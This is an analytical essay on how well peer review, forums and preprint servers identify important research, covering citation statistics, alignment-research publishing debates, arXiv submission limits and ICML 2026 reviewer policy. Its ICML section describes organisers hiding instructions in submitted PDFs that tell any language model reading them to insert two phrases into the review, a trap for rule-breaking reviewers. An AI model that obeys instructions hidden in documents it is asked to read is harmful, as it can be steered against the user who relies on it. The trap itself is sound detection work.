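If review scores help predict later citations, much of their predictive value comes from separating weak papers from strong ones. Looking only at accepted papers removes the weak ones, so the remaining scores are close together, while citations still vary for reasons unrelated to scores. This weakens the correlation, an effect statisticians call restriction of range.

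The size of the effect depends on u, the spread (standard deviation) of scores among the selected papers divided by the spread among all submissions. If r is the correlation across all submissions, then

correlation among selected papers = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

If scores follow a bell curve and the conference accepts the top quarter, u is about 0.49. A correlation of 0.35 across all submissions then becomes

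0.35 × 0.49 ÷ √(1 − 0.35² + 0.35² × 0.49²) = 0.18

Scores vary more among the rejected three-quarters of papers, where u is about 0.73, so the same correlation of 0.35 falls only to 0.26. Reviewers who judged all papers equally well would therefore still seem more accurate on rejected papers than on accepted ones.

By the same formula, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers implies about 0.29 across all submissions, which in turn implies about 0.15 among accepted papers. The actual correlation among accepted papers was 0.05. Restriction of range therefore accounts for about 0.07 of the 0.17 gap between the two groups. The remaining 0.10 is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be chance. The evidence that reviewers are especially bad at judging good papers is therefore weak, although the calculation is approximate because NeurIPS didn't accept papers strictly by score.

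Disagreement among reviewers also lowers the correlation between review scores and citations. If each paper had an unlimited number of reviewers, the correlation would rise from 0.29 to an estimated 0.4 (0.29 divided by the square root of 0.55, the correlation between the two committees' average scores). Even then, review scores would leave most of the variation in citations unexplained.

### Missing papers and the effect of acceptance

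Cortes and Lawrence could not find 584 of the rejected papers, or 46%. They searched for similar titles with the same contact author, so they would have missed papers that were given very different titles. Many of the other missing papers were presumably abandoned drafts with low scores and no citations. Including those would raise the correlation, while including renamed papers that had low scores and later did well would lower it.

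Acceptance itself may also bring citations. When Cortes and Lawrence analyzed accepted and rejected papers together, scores and citations seemed strongly related. They distrusted this result because accepted papers were usually published sooner and reached the conference's audience. Analyzing the two groups separately avoids that problem but narrows the range of scores in each group, which can weaken the correlation.

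Of the papers that both committees reviewed, 22 were accepted by both and 43 by only one. All 65 appeared at the conference, so appearing there could not explain a difference in citations between the two groups. But 65 papers are too few to detect anything but a large difference.

### Later conferences

Larger samples of accepted papers suggest that the true correlation is small but not zero. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* reports correlations of 0.09 to 0.10 between review scores and the logarithm of citations per month for NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2023. For ICLR papers from 2018 to 2023, the yearly correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.19. Each NeurIPS sample has more than 2,000 papers, so even a correlation of 0.09 is unlikely to be due to chance. If the accepted papers were the top-scoring quarter of submissions, a correlation of 0.09 among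 them would correspond to about 0.18 across all submissions.

Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, looked instead for papers that had changed the direction of research. Huang used the citations among 36,113 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 to train a program that gives each paper two positions on a kind of map. One position depends on the work the paper cites and the other on the later work that cites it. Huang treats a large distance between the two as a sign that the paper redirected research. Review scores had almost no correlation with this distance (0.005 at most), and the average distance was about the same for accepted and rejected papers.

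The distance is a doubtful measure of importance, so reviewers' failure to predict it is little cause for alarm. Huang could calculate it for only 22,302 of the papers and ignored citations from outside ICLR. The measure also ranked one of ICLR's best-paper winners, an influential paper on generating images, below about three-quarters of the others.

### Grants and journals in other sciences

Review scores in other sciences also predict citations a little, at least in large samples. In the largest study that Clancy surveys in *What does peer review know?*, Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined more than 100,000 projects that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. Projects whose proposals scored better led to more papers, patents and citations, even after Li and Agha controlled for the field, the year and the applicant's record. The best-scoring proposals were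 about twice as likely as those at the 10th percentile to produce a paper among the most-cited 0.1%.

Ferric Fang and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that the scores predicted nothing outside the top few percent. Clancy prefers Li and Agha's analysis, mainly because they seem to have put citations on a logarithmic scale. Either way, he considers the scores only modestly informative.

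These projects had all won funding, so restriction of range applies here too. A 2009 US stimulus law partly removed that restriction by giving the NIH $1.7 billion for research, which the agency used to fund proposals it would otherwise have turned down. Park, Lee and Kim found that a normally funded proposal had a 7% chance of producing a paper in the most-cited 5% of their sample, compared with 4% for one that needed the stimulus money. Both groups got grants, so the difference can't have arisen because reviewers denied the weaker group money. This is some of the best evidence that reviewers can recognise promising work, though a difference of three percentage points also shows that they often miss it.

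Journals give a similar picture. In Card and DellaVigna's study of economics journals, referees predicted citations even among rejected papers, so the prestige of publication can't fully explain their success. But Teplitskiy and Bakanic found no significant relationship between reviewers' opinions and citations for 167 articles that the *American Sociological Review* published in the 1970s. That sample was small and contained only accepted papers. The reviewers also seem to have been judging something other than likely influence. They wrote mostly about whether the argument was sound, and only about 6% of their negative comments concerned the choice of topic.

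Siler, Lee and Bero followed papers submitted in 2003 and 2004 to three leading medical journals, the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*. Among 89 papers that the journals rejected after review, those with better review scores tended to receive slightly more citations. But the journals had rejected the 14 submissions that later became the most cited.

### Famous rejections need a base rate

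Those 14 rejections are less damning than they sound because such journals accept so few papers. A journal that accepted one submission in twenty at random would reject all 14 about half the time (0.95¹⁴ = 0.49). The result is consistent with random selection, and it is only weak evidence against the possibility that the editors did somewhat better than chance. Other journals also accepted the highly cited papers fairly quickly, always within 500 days.

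In machine learning, the usual example of a rejected paper that became influential is the first one on word2vec, a method of representing words as lists of numbers that became a standard tool in language research. ICLR reportedly rejected the paper in 2013, but other cases are better documented. The most-cited paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 has more citations than all but two of the papers it accepted that year. *ReviewGuard* (Rasool, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rejected paper on MMBench, a test for models that handle both pictures and text. Reviewers gave the paper an average score of 5.25 out of 10, and it now has 1,618 citations.

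Reviewers who recommend rejection seldom turn away a paper that becomes highly cited, so stories of rejected papers that later succeeded describe exceptions. Rasool and colleagues started with 10,253 rejected papers, mostly from ICLR and NeurIPS, and matched 2,365 of them to later publications. By December 2025, 211 of the matched papers (8.9%) had at least 29 citations. If none of the unmatched papers reached 29 citations, about 2% of all the rejected papers did.

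But a conference rejects so many papers that rare mistakes add up. Suppose review scores and citation impact both follow bell curves, and a conference accepts the top quarter of papers by score. The table shows what would happen to the 1% of submissions later cited most.

| Correlation between scores and citation impact | Share of the most-cited 1% accepted | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 75% |
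| 0.29 (estimated above for NeurIPS 2014) | 54% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.7 | 94% | 6% |

Even if the correlation were 0.5, a conference with 10,000 submissions would reject 23 of the 100 that later became the most cited every year. Critics could soon list many famous rejections, even though the reviewers would be doing three times as well as chance. At a correlation of 0.29, the reviewers would do about twice as well as chance and still reject nearly half of the most cited papers.

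### Asking the authors

Authors know their own papers better than any reviewer does, but they have a reason to praise them. To reduce that problem, Su and colleagues asked researchers with several ICML submissions to rank their own papers by quality in January 2023, just after the conference's deadline, and 1,342 did so. The 1,527 papers with usable citation counts came from 797 of these researchers.

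The study compared each author's first-ranked paper with their last-ranked one, then their highest-scoring paper with their lowest-scoring one. This largely removes the effects of fame and subject. The table gives average citations over 16 months for the 280 authors with at least two accepted papers and the 343 with at least two rejected ones. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the measure did not predict citations.

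| Papers | How the team sorted them | Top paper | Bottom paper | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Author's ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 | 0.009 |
| Accepted | Final review score | 25.6 | 17.6 | 0.13 |
| Rejected | Author's ranking | 12.4 | 6.4 | 0.0008 |
| Rejected | Final review score | 10.0 | 9.2 | 0.65 |

For accepted papers, the rankings' advantage over review scores depends heavily on the most-cited paper, which had 979 citations. Its authors ranked it first, but its final score of 5 was lower than their other submissions' scores, so it falls in the top group by ranking and the bottom group by score. With 280 authors in the comparison, it adds about 3.5 citations to its group's average. Without it, the top and bottom groups would average roughly 24 and 14 citations by ranking and 26 and 14 by review score, so the scores would do just as well. The 75th percentiles, which one extreme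 paper barely affects, are the same for both methods, at 21 citations for the top group and 15 for the bottom group.

The evidence from rejected papers is stronger. Rejected papers that their authors ranked first had about twice as many citations as those they ranked last, and no single paper can explain that gap. Citations were almost the same for papers with high and low review scores. Still, the typical difference between first-ranked and last-ranked papers was small, with medians of 3 and 2 citations among rejected papers and 8 and 6 among accepted ones.

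Su and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for this pattern. The average arXiv posting dates for authors' first- and last-ranked papers were only four days apart. The pattern remained when the team removed self-citations, and it also appeared in GitHub stars.

Authors' rankings might predict citations partly because authors promote the papers they rank highest. Su and colleagues reply that first-ranked papers received more than twice as many citations in the two months after ICML opened, too soon for conference talks to have had much effect. But authors can promote a preprint long before the conference, and more than half of the papers were on arXiv before their authors received reviews.

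The team also looked at the 22 papers with more than 150 citations. Of these, 17 were ranked first by at least one of their authors, 14 had the highest final score among an author's submissions, and 15 were accepted by ICML. Even random rankings would have put about 11 of the 22 first, because the 797 authors could give first place to as many as about half of the 1,527 papers. Acceptance is probably more selective, since ICML rejects most submissions, yet it included nearly as many of the highly cited papers. But acceptance may also have helped those 15 papers collect citations.

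### If the rankings counted

Authors who ranked their own papers in the 2023 study had no reason to lie, because their rankings did not affect any decisions. Weijie Su, who co-wrote the study, had already designed the Isotonic Mechanism for using such rankings in real decisions. It changes the review scores of an author's papers as little as possible to make them fit the author's ranking.

Suppose an author expects reviewers to give her two papers 7 and 5. If she ranks them in that order, the scores stay the same. If she reverses the order, both scores become 6, the closest to the original scores that don't contradict her ranking. The mathematical argument for honesty depends on the assumption that each extra point is worth more to her than the last, so that she would rather have one outstanding paper than two average ones. She then prefers 7 and 5, and ranks the papers honestly. But if the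 conference accepts every paper that scores at least 6, the false ranking gets both papers in, while the honest one gets in only the first.

Several statisticians and computer scientists raised this problem when a journal invited comments on the experiment. In *Rejoinder*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept that it is serious and add that a lab head might favour a student who is about to graduate, and that authors could learn over several years how to exploit the system. *From Authors to Reviewers (2025)* suggests also asking reviewers to rank the papers they read. That would also help authors with only one submission, who have nothing to rank. In 2023, only 24.3% of ICML's authors had two or more papers, although 77% of papers had at least one such author.

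In 2026, ICML cautiously began using authors' rankings of their own papers. ICML's account of that year's changes says the organisers flag a paper for its area chair when its review scores differ widely from its author's ranking. Su and Su, in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, present this as a way to catch poor reviews. Authors gain less from lying about their rankings when the most they can get is a second look at a paper. Su and colleagues were also running an experiment at the conference and expected to report on it later that year.

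Even an honest ranking of one researcher's papers can only help an area chair decide which of them deserves attention. It can't show whether that paper is better than another researcher's worst paper.

### Early citations and conference names

For readers who can wait a year, early citations are a much better guide than any of these. Church and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between the citations that 3,710 language-research papers from 2016 received in 2017 and those they received in 2020. For about a million biomedical papers, the correlation was 0.75. The conference or journal in which a language paper appeared was a far weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.14 at most.

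They also predicted each paper's percentile rank in its fourth year. For the language papers, having ten or more early citations instead of none raised the prediction by about 55 percentile points. Publication in the field's leading journal, *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, raised it by about 7 points.

However, a few early citations do not always predict later citations better than acceptance at a good conference does. Language papers from 2017 with at least three citations in their first year averaged 15.7 citations in their fourth, while papers at that year's main ACL conference averaged 20.3. Papers with at least ten early citations averaged 35.3.

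The comparison also favours early citations. A conference has to choose papers before publication, while early citations come afterwards and may partly result from the conference's choice. Church and colleagues also compared each venue's papers with all other papers, including those at equally selective venues, which makes any one venue look less informative.

Using early citations to predict later ones is also partly circular, because whatever biases the first year's count, such as a fashionable topic or a famous author, also biases the fourth year's. A correlation of 0.81 therefore shows that papers cited often early on tend to be cited often later, but not that the first people to cite a paper recognised its importance.

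Church and colleagues propose to stop reviewing most papers, a plan they call "Don't Do It". Authors would post their work on arXiv, and committees would review only papers that had impressive early citations or a nomination from a thesis adviser or an established researcher in industry. Anyone who nominated a paper would have to review four others. People who had already cited a paper would make good reviewers, since they have presumably read it. The plan would end double-blind review, and Church and colleagues admit that it could give already successful researchers a further advantage. Nominations would get some uncited papers reviewed, but mainly those whose authors had influential supporters.

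### Software that predicts citations

A program that could predict citations from a paper's text would avoid the year's wait. Rasool and colleagues first trained a small language model to imitate human reviews, then rewarded it for giving accepted papers ratings that matched their later citations. They tested the system, ReviewGuard, on the 2,365 rejected papers that had later appeared elsewhere.

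Across all 2,365 papers, ReviewGuard's ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with later citations. The headline figure of 0.78 comes from a test on only the 1,000 papers that turned out to be the most cited, which an editor can't select in advance. In that test, the correlation was 0.49 for human reviewers and 0.53 for simple models using information such as topic, year and authors.

Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. ReviewGuard's correlation was 0.79 in a random fifth of the same 2,365 papers, and chance can hardly explain the difference from 0.61. Human reviewers gave an average score of 5.32 to the 100 most-cited papers in the test and 5.06 to the 100 least-cited, with no steady trend in between. Their scores' correlation of 0.49 with citations would normally produce a much clearer decline.

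ReviewGuard also misses most of the papers it was built to find. It gave a rating of 7 or more to about 20 (9.5%) of the 211 rejected papers that reached 29 citations. Human reviewers had rated only about three (1.4%) that highly.

Zhao and colleagues, whose system rewrites papers to attract citations, report that its criteria predicted a paper's influential citations with an average error of about 2, compared with nearly 5 for a model that used human review scores and 5.3 for guessing the average every time. These numbers are also hard to interpret. Papers in the whole dataset averaged only 2.07 influential citations, and guessing the average can't give an error of more than twice the average, so the test papers must have differed from the rest. Guessing zero for every paper would be a useful comparison, because the error would equal the average count, which in the whole dataset is almost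 as low as the system's error.

Both systems were trained and tested on citations, so good results show that they can predict attention, including attention due to a fashionable subject. Rasool and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and found that ReviewGuard still beat human reviewers after adjusting for field and year. They oppose using it to accept or reject papers, partly because authors would rewrite their titles and abstracts to get better predictions from it. They didn't test how easily authors could manipulate it.

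## What alignment research shows about publishing on a forum

AI alignment researchers published much of their early work on personal blogs and a shared forum, where readers rather than committees decided what deserved attention. They have argued for years about whether this was a mistake.

In a November 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that people might build human-level AI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence, and that researchers should therefore already be working out how to align such systems. Morgan S (2026), in *Prosaic AI alignment*, calls the post foundational, along with a preprint from the same year, and says that the post's outlook became more or less standard even among people who had forgotten the original arguments. This shows that an unreviewed post can shape a field. It also suggests that many people adopted the post's conclusion without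 checking its reasoning.

Some early alignment researchers had little choice but to publish on a forum, because conference reviewers didn't know how to judge their work. A common example is logical induction, a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It doesn't improve results on a standard test, and few reviewers knew why anyone would want it.

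### How the Alignment Forum works

The AI Alignment Forum opened on 29 October 2018 and replaced a forum from about 2015, according to the EA Forum. The team behind LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and decision-making, built it. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) wrote that one of the forum's main goals was to help new people start technical research. The founders said that twenty years earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal, but a forum could now offer much faster and more comprehensive peer review.

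Anyone can read the forum, but only members can post to it directly. Everything on it also appears on LessWrong, where outsiders can write, and a member or moderator can promote an outsider's post to the forum. A moderator once described three ways to become a member: writing good comments on LessWrong, being known for good alignment work, or attending certain events. Before one of those events, the moderator had reviewed many old applications and approved three or four people.

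The forum is less open than arXiv, but it mostly screens authors rather than papers. Admitted authors can post whatever they like on the subject without a referee's approval.

Readers vote posts and comments up or down. The votes add up to a score called karma, and votes from people with more karma count for more. The front page favours posts that are both recent and highly rated, so a post that attracts few votes in its first days soon drops off it. One researcher said they often went months without reading the forum, and then had little motivation to comment on a post that was already two months old.

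Several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments by the forum's third birthday, according to its guide *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*. That is about 4.5 comments per post, whereas few biology and medical preprints receive any. The two are hard to compare, because the forum's readers share an interest and are already logged in, and its total includes authors' replies and brief remarks. The average also doesn't show how many posts got no comments. The founders were clearly right about speed, since a comment can arrive within an hour. Whether the reviewing is more comprehensive depends on how many comments came from people who had worked through the argument, which nobody seems to have counted.

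### Voting again a year later

LessWrong also holds a yearly review in which readers reassess posts that are at least a year old. Users nominate posts, and a preliminary vote shows which ones most need attention. People then write reviews, which appear with the original posts, and a final vote ranks the posts. The organisers have used the results to choose essays for printed books. In the round for posts from 2021, users nominated 88 posts on alignment.

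One of the site's organisers encouraged alignment researchers to use that round to test whether the field could review its own work. Many of them had been asking for more review, but the organiser had hesitated to set up anything official because the field had few shared standards of quality.

A delayed vote has advantages over a conference decision. After a year, people know whether anyone has built on an idea or found a flaw in it. Voters can also credit a post that changed how they think but that they never had reason to cite. But someone has to remember a post to nominate it, so the review is poorly suited to finding good work that everyone missed. Many of the voters also presumably read and upvoted the same posts when they first appeared. If they rank those posts highly again, it shows that their opinion lasted, but this is weaker evidence than agreement from new readers.

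A well-known alignment researcher doubted that the reviews would help much. Reviewers would have to reason better than the authors to fix the field's confused arguments, and they would probably repeat old disputes about whether a line of research was worth pursuing instead of examining the details. This researcher already gave authors detailed technical comments, often in private, and guessed that publishing the private ones would take perhaps ten times the work, because strangers would need far more explanation.

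Someone replied that reviewers don't need to be better than authors, as long as they make different mistakes. This is right about finding errors, since a second reader who is no cleverer than the author can still notice a missing assumption. A second reader helps less with judging importance, because people who disagree about which problems matter will still disagree after checking every step.

### The argument over a journal

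In 2021 a researcher who had recently finished a computer science PhD proposed a *Journal of AI Alignment*. Papers that suited neither conferences nor ordinary journals had no suitable venue, and authors who left them on arXiv or the forum struggled to get detailed criticism. The most careful reviewing happened in private Google documents, which helped only authors who knew the right people. Other readers couldn't see the criticism and could at best guess from the acknowledgements that someone had looked at the paper.

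The journal's editors would have included someone from each large alignment group and some independent researchers. At least one reviewer of each paper would have come from a different part of the field. Reviews would have been public and signed, because anonymity was mostly a pretence in such a small field. By the end of their doctorate, the proposer could often tell who had reviewed a paper.

Most replies were unenthusiastic. One researcher argued that a journal mainly certifies quality, and that a new one would have no prestige. Leading conferences had begun to accept safety papers, about ten in the previous year, and their authors would become reviewers who understood the subject. A weak journal might interrupt this progress and even attract ridicule. The researcher thought a journal might be worth starting in one and a half to three years. Others doubted that a journal's reviews would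 be better than informal feedback. A former physicist said the only useful comment they had ever received from a referee pointed out a typo in an equation. There were also fears that a separate journal would isolate alignment from the rest of AI.

Another objection was that alignment researchers often choose a problem because universities neglect it. Using a journal to gain academic prestige for such work therefore means trying to please people who don't yet think the problem matters. If those people change their minds, the researchers will tend to move on to other neglected problems.

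The proposer then suggested a smaller scheme in which people would earn a token by writing a review and use it to have their own post reviewed. This would have dealt with the shortage of feedback without claiming to offer prestige. The two are easy to confuse, but a knowledgeable reader can help an author improve a paper without providing the name a hiring committee would need to recognise for the author to get a university job.

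### Papers or blog posts?

Two years later a machine-learning academic complained that alignment researchers outside universities were writing only for one another. The academic argued that these researchers could reach far more people who might help, including strangers with relevant expertise, by submitting proper papers to machine-learning conferences, and proposed that funders support only work that outsiders can read. The academic added, cynically, that someone who doesn't publish makes newcomers come and ask about the work, and avoids competition from people with better skills.

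Several people rejected the cynical part because anyone can read a forum post for free, while many journals charge for access. The ordinary explanation, that writing for academics is tedious and slow, seems sufficient.

The best reply came from a researcher who worked on alignment and neuroscience and had published no peer-reviewed papers on either since starting full-time two years earlier. The researcher agreed that explaining research to outsiders was worthwhile, but thought conference papers were an inefficient way to do it, because for some projects, aiming at a conference could halve the amount of research done or push people towards questions that reviewers already liked. The researcher contacted neuroscientists directly, and was confident many more of them knew the ideas from blog posts and conversations than would have found them in a journal. One neuroscientist said the researcher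 might be the first person, apart from close collaborators and referees, to have read a certain paper in detail.

Supporters of academic publishing answered that few people are so energetic, and that someone without a doctorate needs a record that strangers can assess. They added that an author does all the work of writing a paper clearly, while its readers get most of the benefit. Authors can therefore be right that a paper isn't worth their time and still write fewer papers than the field needs.

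Some outsiders found the posts hard to use. One person who showed them to machine-learning researchers reported that some dismissed the work because they had never heard of the author, while others couldn't connect it to any mathematics or code, so couldn't even say it was wrong. Peer review would help with the author's obscurity, but clearer writing would solve much of the difficulty in understanding the work, wherever it appeared.

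Many people on both sides could accept arXiv as a compromise, because it makes work easy to cite without the delay of peer review. But it still requires some of the effort that forum writers hoped to avoid. arXiv's moderators rejected some forum posts hastily converted into papers, and accepted others that their writers had revised and expanded.

### Do upvotes do the work of peer review?

Also in 2023, a doctoral student in AI safety at Oxford criticized the idea that the forum is a kind of peer review. Commenters may not be experts, and they can't stop publication, so authors don't have to take them seriously. If an author and a critic are still arguing after six replies, the post usually stays as it is and hardly anyone reads the argument. The whole community may also take for granted ideas it has never defended to outsiders.

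The student's main argument was that almost every academic discipline and many governments rely on peer review, so people should trust it over a small group's alternative unless they have very good evidence. But journals didn't choose refereeing by comparing it with other ways of finding good work, which weakens this argument. The student also counted it as peer review when a whole community of experts comes to accept an idea, as physicists did with general relativity. The best forum posts could also pass peer review under that definition, so it can't show that a committee is necessary.

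The student cited their own proof that a certain kind of agent, if made cautious enough, would not try to kill everyone but would still be at least as intelligent as a human. A leading conference on AI theory had published the proof, but the forum post about it got 22 upvotes and one comment. The student took this as a failure of the forum, though the most popular reply disputed parts of the student's account. The two responses to the proof don't necessarily conflict, because conference reviewers may have been judging whether the theorem was correct and new, while forum readers were deciding whether it would help with real systems.

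The student's advice to officials is easier to defend, because a government adviser can't follow every technical dispute on a forum and has good reason to wait until people outside the community have examined a claim. Researchers can read unreviewed work that would matter if true, and then try to turn it into something outsiders can test.

### The missing comparison

Alignment research shows that a field can grow, recruit people and agree on some of its important texts without relying on referees. It doesn't show that the forum's readers picked out the best work, because nobody had a committee judge the same posts for comparison. It is also hard to tell how much of the field's success came from the forum, because funding for alignment and public interest in AI grew too, and both would have brought readers to the field under almost any system. Some alignment papers were also appearing at peer-reviewed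 conferences by 2021, so the field didn't do entirely without referees.

Citation counts would reveal little about how well forums identify important research, because many forum posts are cited by links in other posts, which citation databases often miss. Nobody seems to have counted how many highly rated posts later turned out to contain serious errors, either. A fair test would be to have specialists rate a random sample of old posts, including low-scoring ones, with the names and votes removed. If they liked many of the neglected posts, readers would have been missing good work, whereas disliking most of them would suggest that readers had good reason not to comment.

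### The Alignment Journal

Five years after the first proposal, a different group started a journal. In April 2026, Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues set out their plans for it in *An Alignment Journal*. They think a few forum posts and preprints get deep scrutiny, but all except the most popular work often lacks expert review. They also think conferences rush their reviewers and prefer short-term performance gains to understanding.

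The journal intends to pay its reviewers. One possible schedule, which the editors expect to revise, is:

payment = ($100 + $20 per page) × 2 if the review is excellent + $100 for each week early + $300 for writing the reviewer abstract

A reviewer would earn $600 for submitting an ordinary review of a 20-page paper one week early, or $1,500 for submitting an excellent one two weeks early with the abstract. Riedel and colleagues consider about $3,000 per paper reasonable because they estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. Payment could cause problems, for example if reviewers suspect that editors pay more for favourable reviews, and some government employees can't accept the money.

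The reviewer abstract is a public summary of one to three paragraphs that helps people decide whether to read the paper. The organisers tried it on the proceedings of a 2025 alignment conference. The reviewer of a decision theory paper by Abram Demski explained what was new, then warned that the theorems rested on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for surprising mathematics might be disappointed. That is far more useful than a bare acceptance. But authors who can't agree with the reviewer on the wording may withdraw their paper, which gives the reviewer some reason to be gentle.

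Reviewers stay anonymous until the journal accepts a paper, when it normally publishes their names. They know who the authors are from the start. Riedel and colleagues consider it hopeless to hide authors' names now that preprints are common and language models can guess who wrote a text. They may be right in such a small field. But ICML's reviewers had rarely come across the preprinted papers they were assigned, so hiding names can still protect some unknown authors, and the journal gives up that protection.

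The Alignment Journal's stated aim is to publish careful foundational work that is often difficult to evaluate. To be accepted, a paper must be correct, improve understanding, and be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. Reviewers therefore have to judge importance as well as soundness, a much harder task than TMLR originally gave its reviewers. The editors also plan awards, some chosen long after publication, which would give the journal its own delayed judgement of papers.

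MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced on 22 October that anyone could submit to *The Alignment Journal*, which had previously required an invitation. Its homepage then listed four papers under review and none published. Researchers could volunteer there to review any of the four, and three of the nine reviewer places were filled.

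## How each method copes with a flood of papers

AI has made papers quick to write, but readers and reviewers have no more time than before. In *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, Raffel (2026) gave a coding agent a few papers to start from and a general outline of how to do research, and found that it could produce a plausible submission within hours. According to the Chinese technology writer 闻乐 (2026), the researcher Raphael Wimmer used an AI tool to write up a fictitious experiment in 54 seconds.

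### The limit on arXiv

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024. It then took only two years for the monthly total to nearly double again, to 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions to its artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in those two years. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced arXiv's response and added that September's papers had produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

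arXiv's volunteer moderators look at every submission, so a backlog delays everybody. Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors were sending in many poor papers, which could delay good ones by days or weeks. arXiv complained of papers with little substance, single studies cut into several papers, and dense text written by AI. It still allows authors to use AI if they disclose it and the research meets its standards.

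Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed each person to submit at most two papers per calendar month, in all subjects combined. A rejected paper counts towards this limit, because a moderator has already spent time on it, but a paper withdrawn before arXiv announces it does not. Nobody may have more than three submissions in progress at once, a rule that 闻乐 dates to 2024. arXiv makes no exception for conference deadlines. A paper counts only towards the monthly limit of the person who submits it, not those of the other authors.

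Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of the cap. October has one more day than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%, compared with average growth of nearly 3% a month over the previous two years. That could be a slight slowdown, but one month is too short to tell.

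Groups can easily get round the rule by rotating who submits their papers, but a researcher who works alone can't. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do this, and Avasthi (2026) points out that paper mills, which produce fake papers for sale, can do it too.

Avasthi complains more broadly that arXiv has slowed everyone down to suit its moderators, even though a small group causes most of the trouble. This can hold up a laboratory that finishes three papers at once after two years' work, or a student who wants to post several thesis chapters. Avasthi also dislikes arXiv's request for "complete, polished" work, because preprint servers let people share failed experiments and early results that no journal wants.

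A limit aimed at the worst offenders would be fairer, and arXiv moderators used to restrict people who submitted far more than anyone could plausibly write. AI has made that test unreliable, because nobody knows how many papers one person can now honestly write in a month. A flat limit works without knowing that number, which is a good reason to use one temporarily. Boboris calls arXiv's flat limit a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools, but Avasthi notes that arXiv has set no conditions for lifting it.

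### Bans for unchecked AI text

In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they failed to check a language model's output. Examples in CERN Courier (2026) include references to papers that don't exist and comments the model left in the text, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. In late 2025 arXiv had already stopped accepting computer science surveys and position papers that had not passed peer review. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an existing author, whereas an academic email address had previously been enough.

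An advantage of the ban is that a moderator can confirm that a reference is invented without judging the research. The main objection is the number of references to check. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the policy but doubted that arXiv could police it. If the average paper lists 40 references, October's submissions contained about 1.7 million. Software can search for them, but a person has to confirm that a paper it can't find doesn't exist before arXiv bans anyone. Authors can also run the same software before submitting and delete the fake references, which removes the evidence without improving the research.

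An expert quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) raised the problem that arXiv's stated mission is to share papers quickly and freely rather than to check their quality.

### What is left for readers to sort

arXiv can ration submissions and still leave readers to decide which papers matter, as long as its moderators only remove fakes and obvious rubbish. A moderator who rejects an invented experiment saves thousands of people a few minutes each and takes no interesting choice away from them. Rejecting a genuine paper for being too thin or too narrow is different, because it is a judgement about importance. A busy volunteer then makes it without the written reports that a conference would require.

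LeCun expected authors to hold back weak work to protect their reputations, and the limit of two submissions a month gives them another reason to choose carefully. But the limit doesn't help anyone pick an important paper out of the 40,000 or so that still arrive each month.

Open publication depends on readers who respond to papers, and there are too few of them. The outsiders who broke the ICLR 2018 defences were three specialists, and they tested nine papers. If a subject now has six times as many papers and the same number of willing critics, each paper gets a sixth of the scrutiny. Readers will probably rely more on familiar names, which makes it harder for unknown authors to get noticed. Open publication still distributes papers well, but it has become a worse way to find the important ones.

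### ICML's rules for reviewers

Conferences are also short of reviewers, but they can compel people to help. In 2026 ICML required authors to nominate a qualified reviewer for every submission, and anyone with four or more papers had to take part in reviewing or organising. The main track's 17,310 reviewers wrote 90,822 reviews, or about five each.

ICML had banned reviewers from using language models in 2025. For 2026 it offered two policies:

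- The conservative policy banned language models at every stage of reviewing.
- The permissive policy allowed reviewers to use one to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own writing. They could not ask it to find strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors or write the review.

Authors insisted on the conservative policy for 29.4% of main-track papers. Half the reviewers were happy with either policy, and among the rest, twice as many wanted the permissive policy as wanted the ban.

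The organisers also hid instructions in each PDF that told any language model reading it to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by accident. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers found violations in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models. They deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because their authors had nominated reviewers who broke the rule. They also dismissed 51 reviewers who had used a model in more than half of their reviews.

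The trap caught only careless reviewers, mostly those who gave a model the PDF and pasted its answer into the review. In an anonymous survey that Dudík reports, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted doing something it prohibited. Many blamed their workload or said they couldn't tell what was allowed.

Ben Recht, writing in Theory of Computing Report's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* (2026), called the operation absurd. He predicted that reviewers would check for hidden instructions next time, and argued that adding rules makes reviewing more mechanical and so better suited to machines. The prediction is reasonable, since Agarwal and colleagues concede that the trap is easy to avoid. Still, authors who had asked for human reviewers were entitled to get them, and a rule that nobody enforces would not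 have protected them. The ban does less for the quality of reviews, because a reviewer who skims a paper and writes three vague paragraphs unaided still complies with it.

### What the ICML experiment can show

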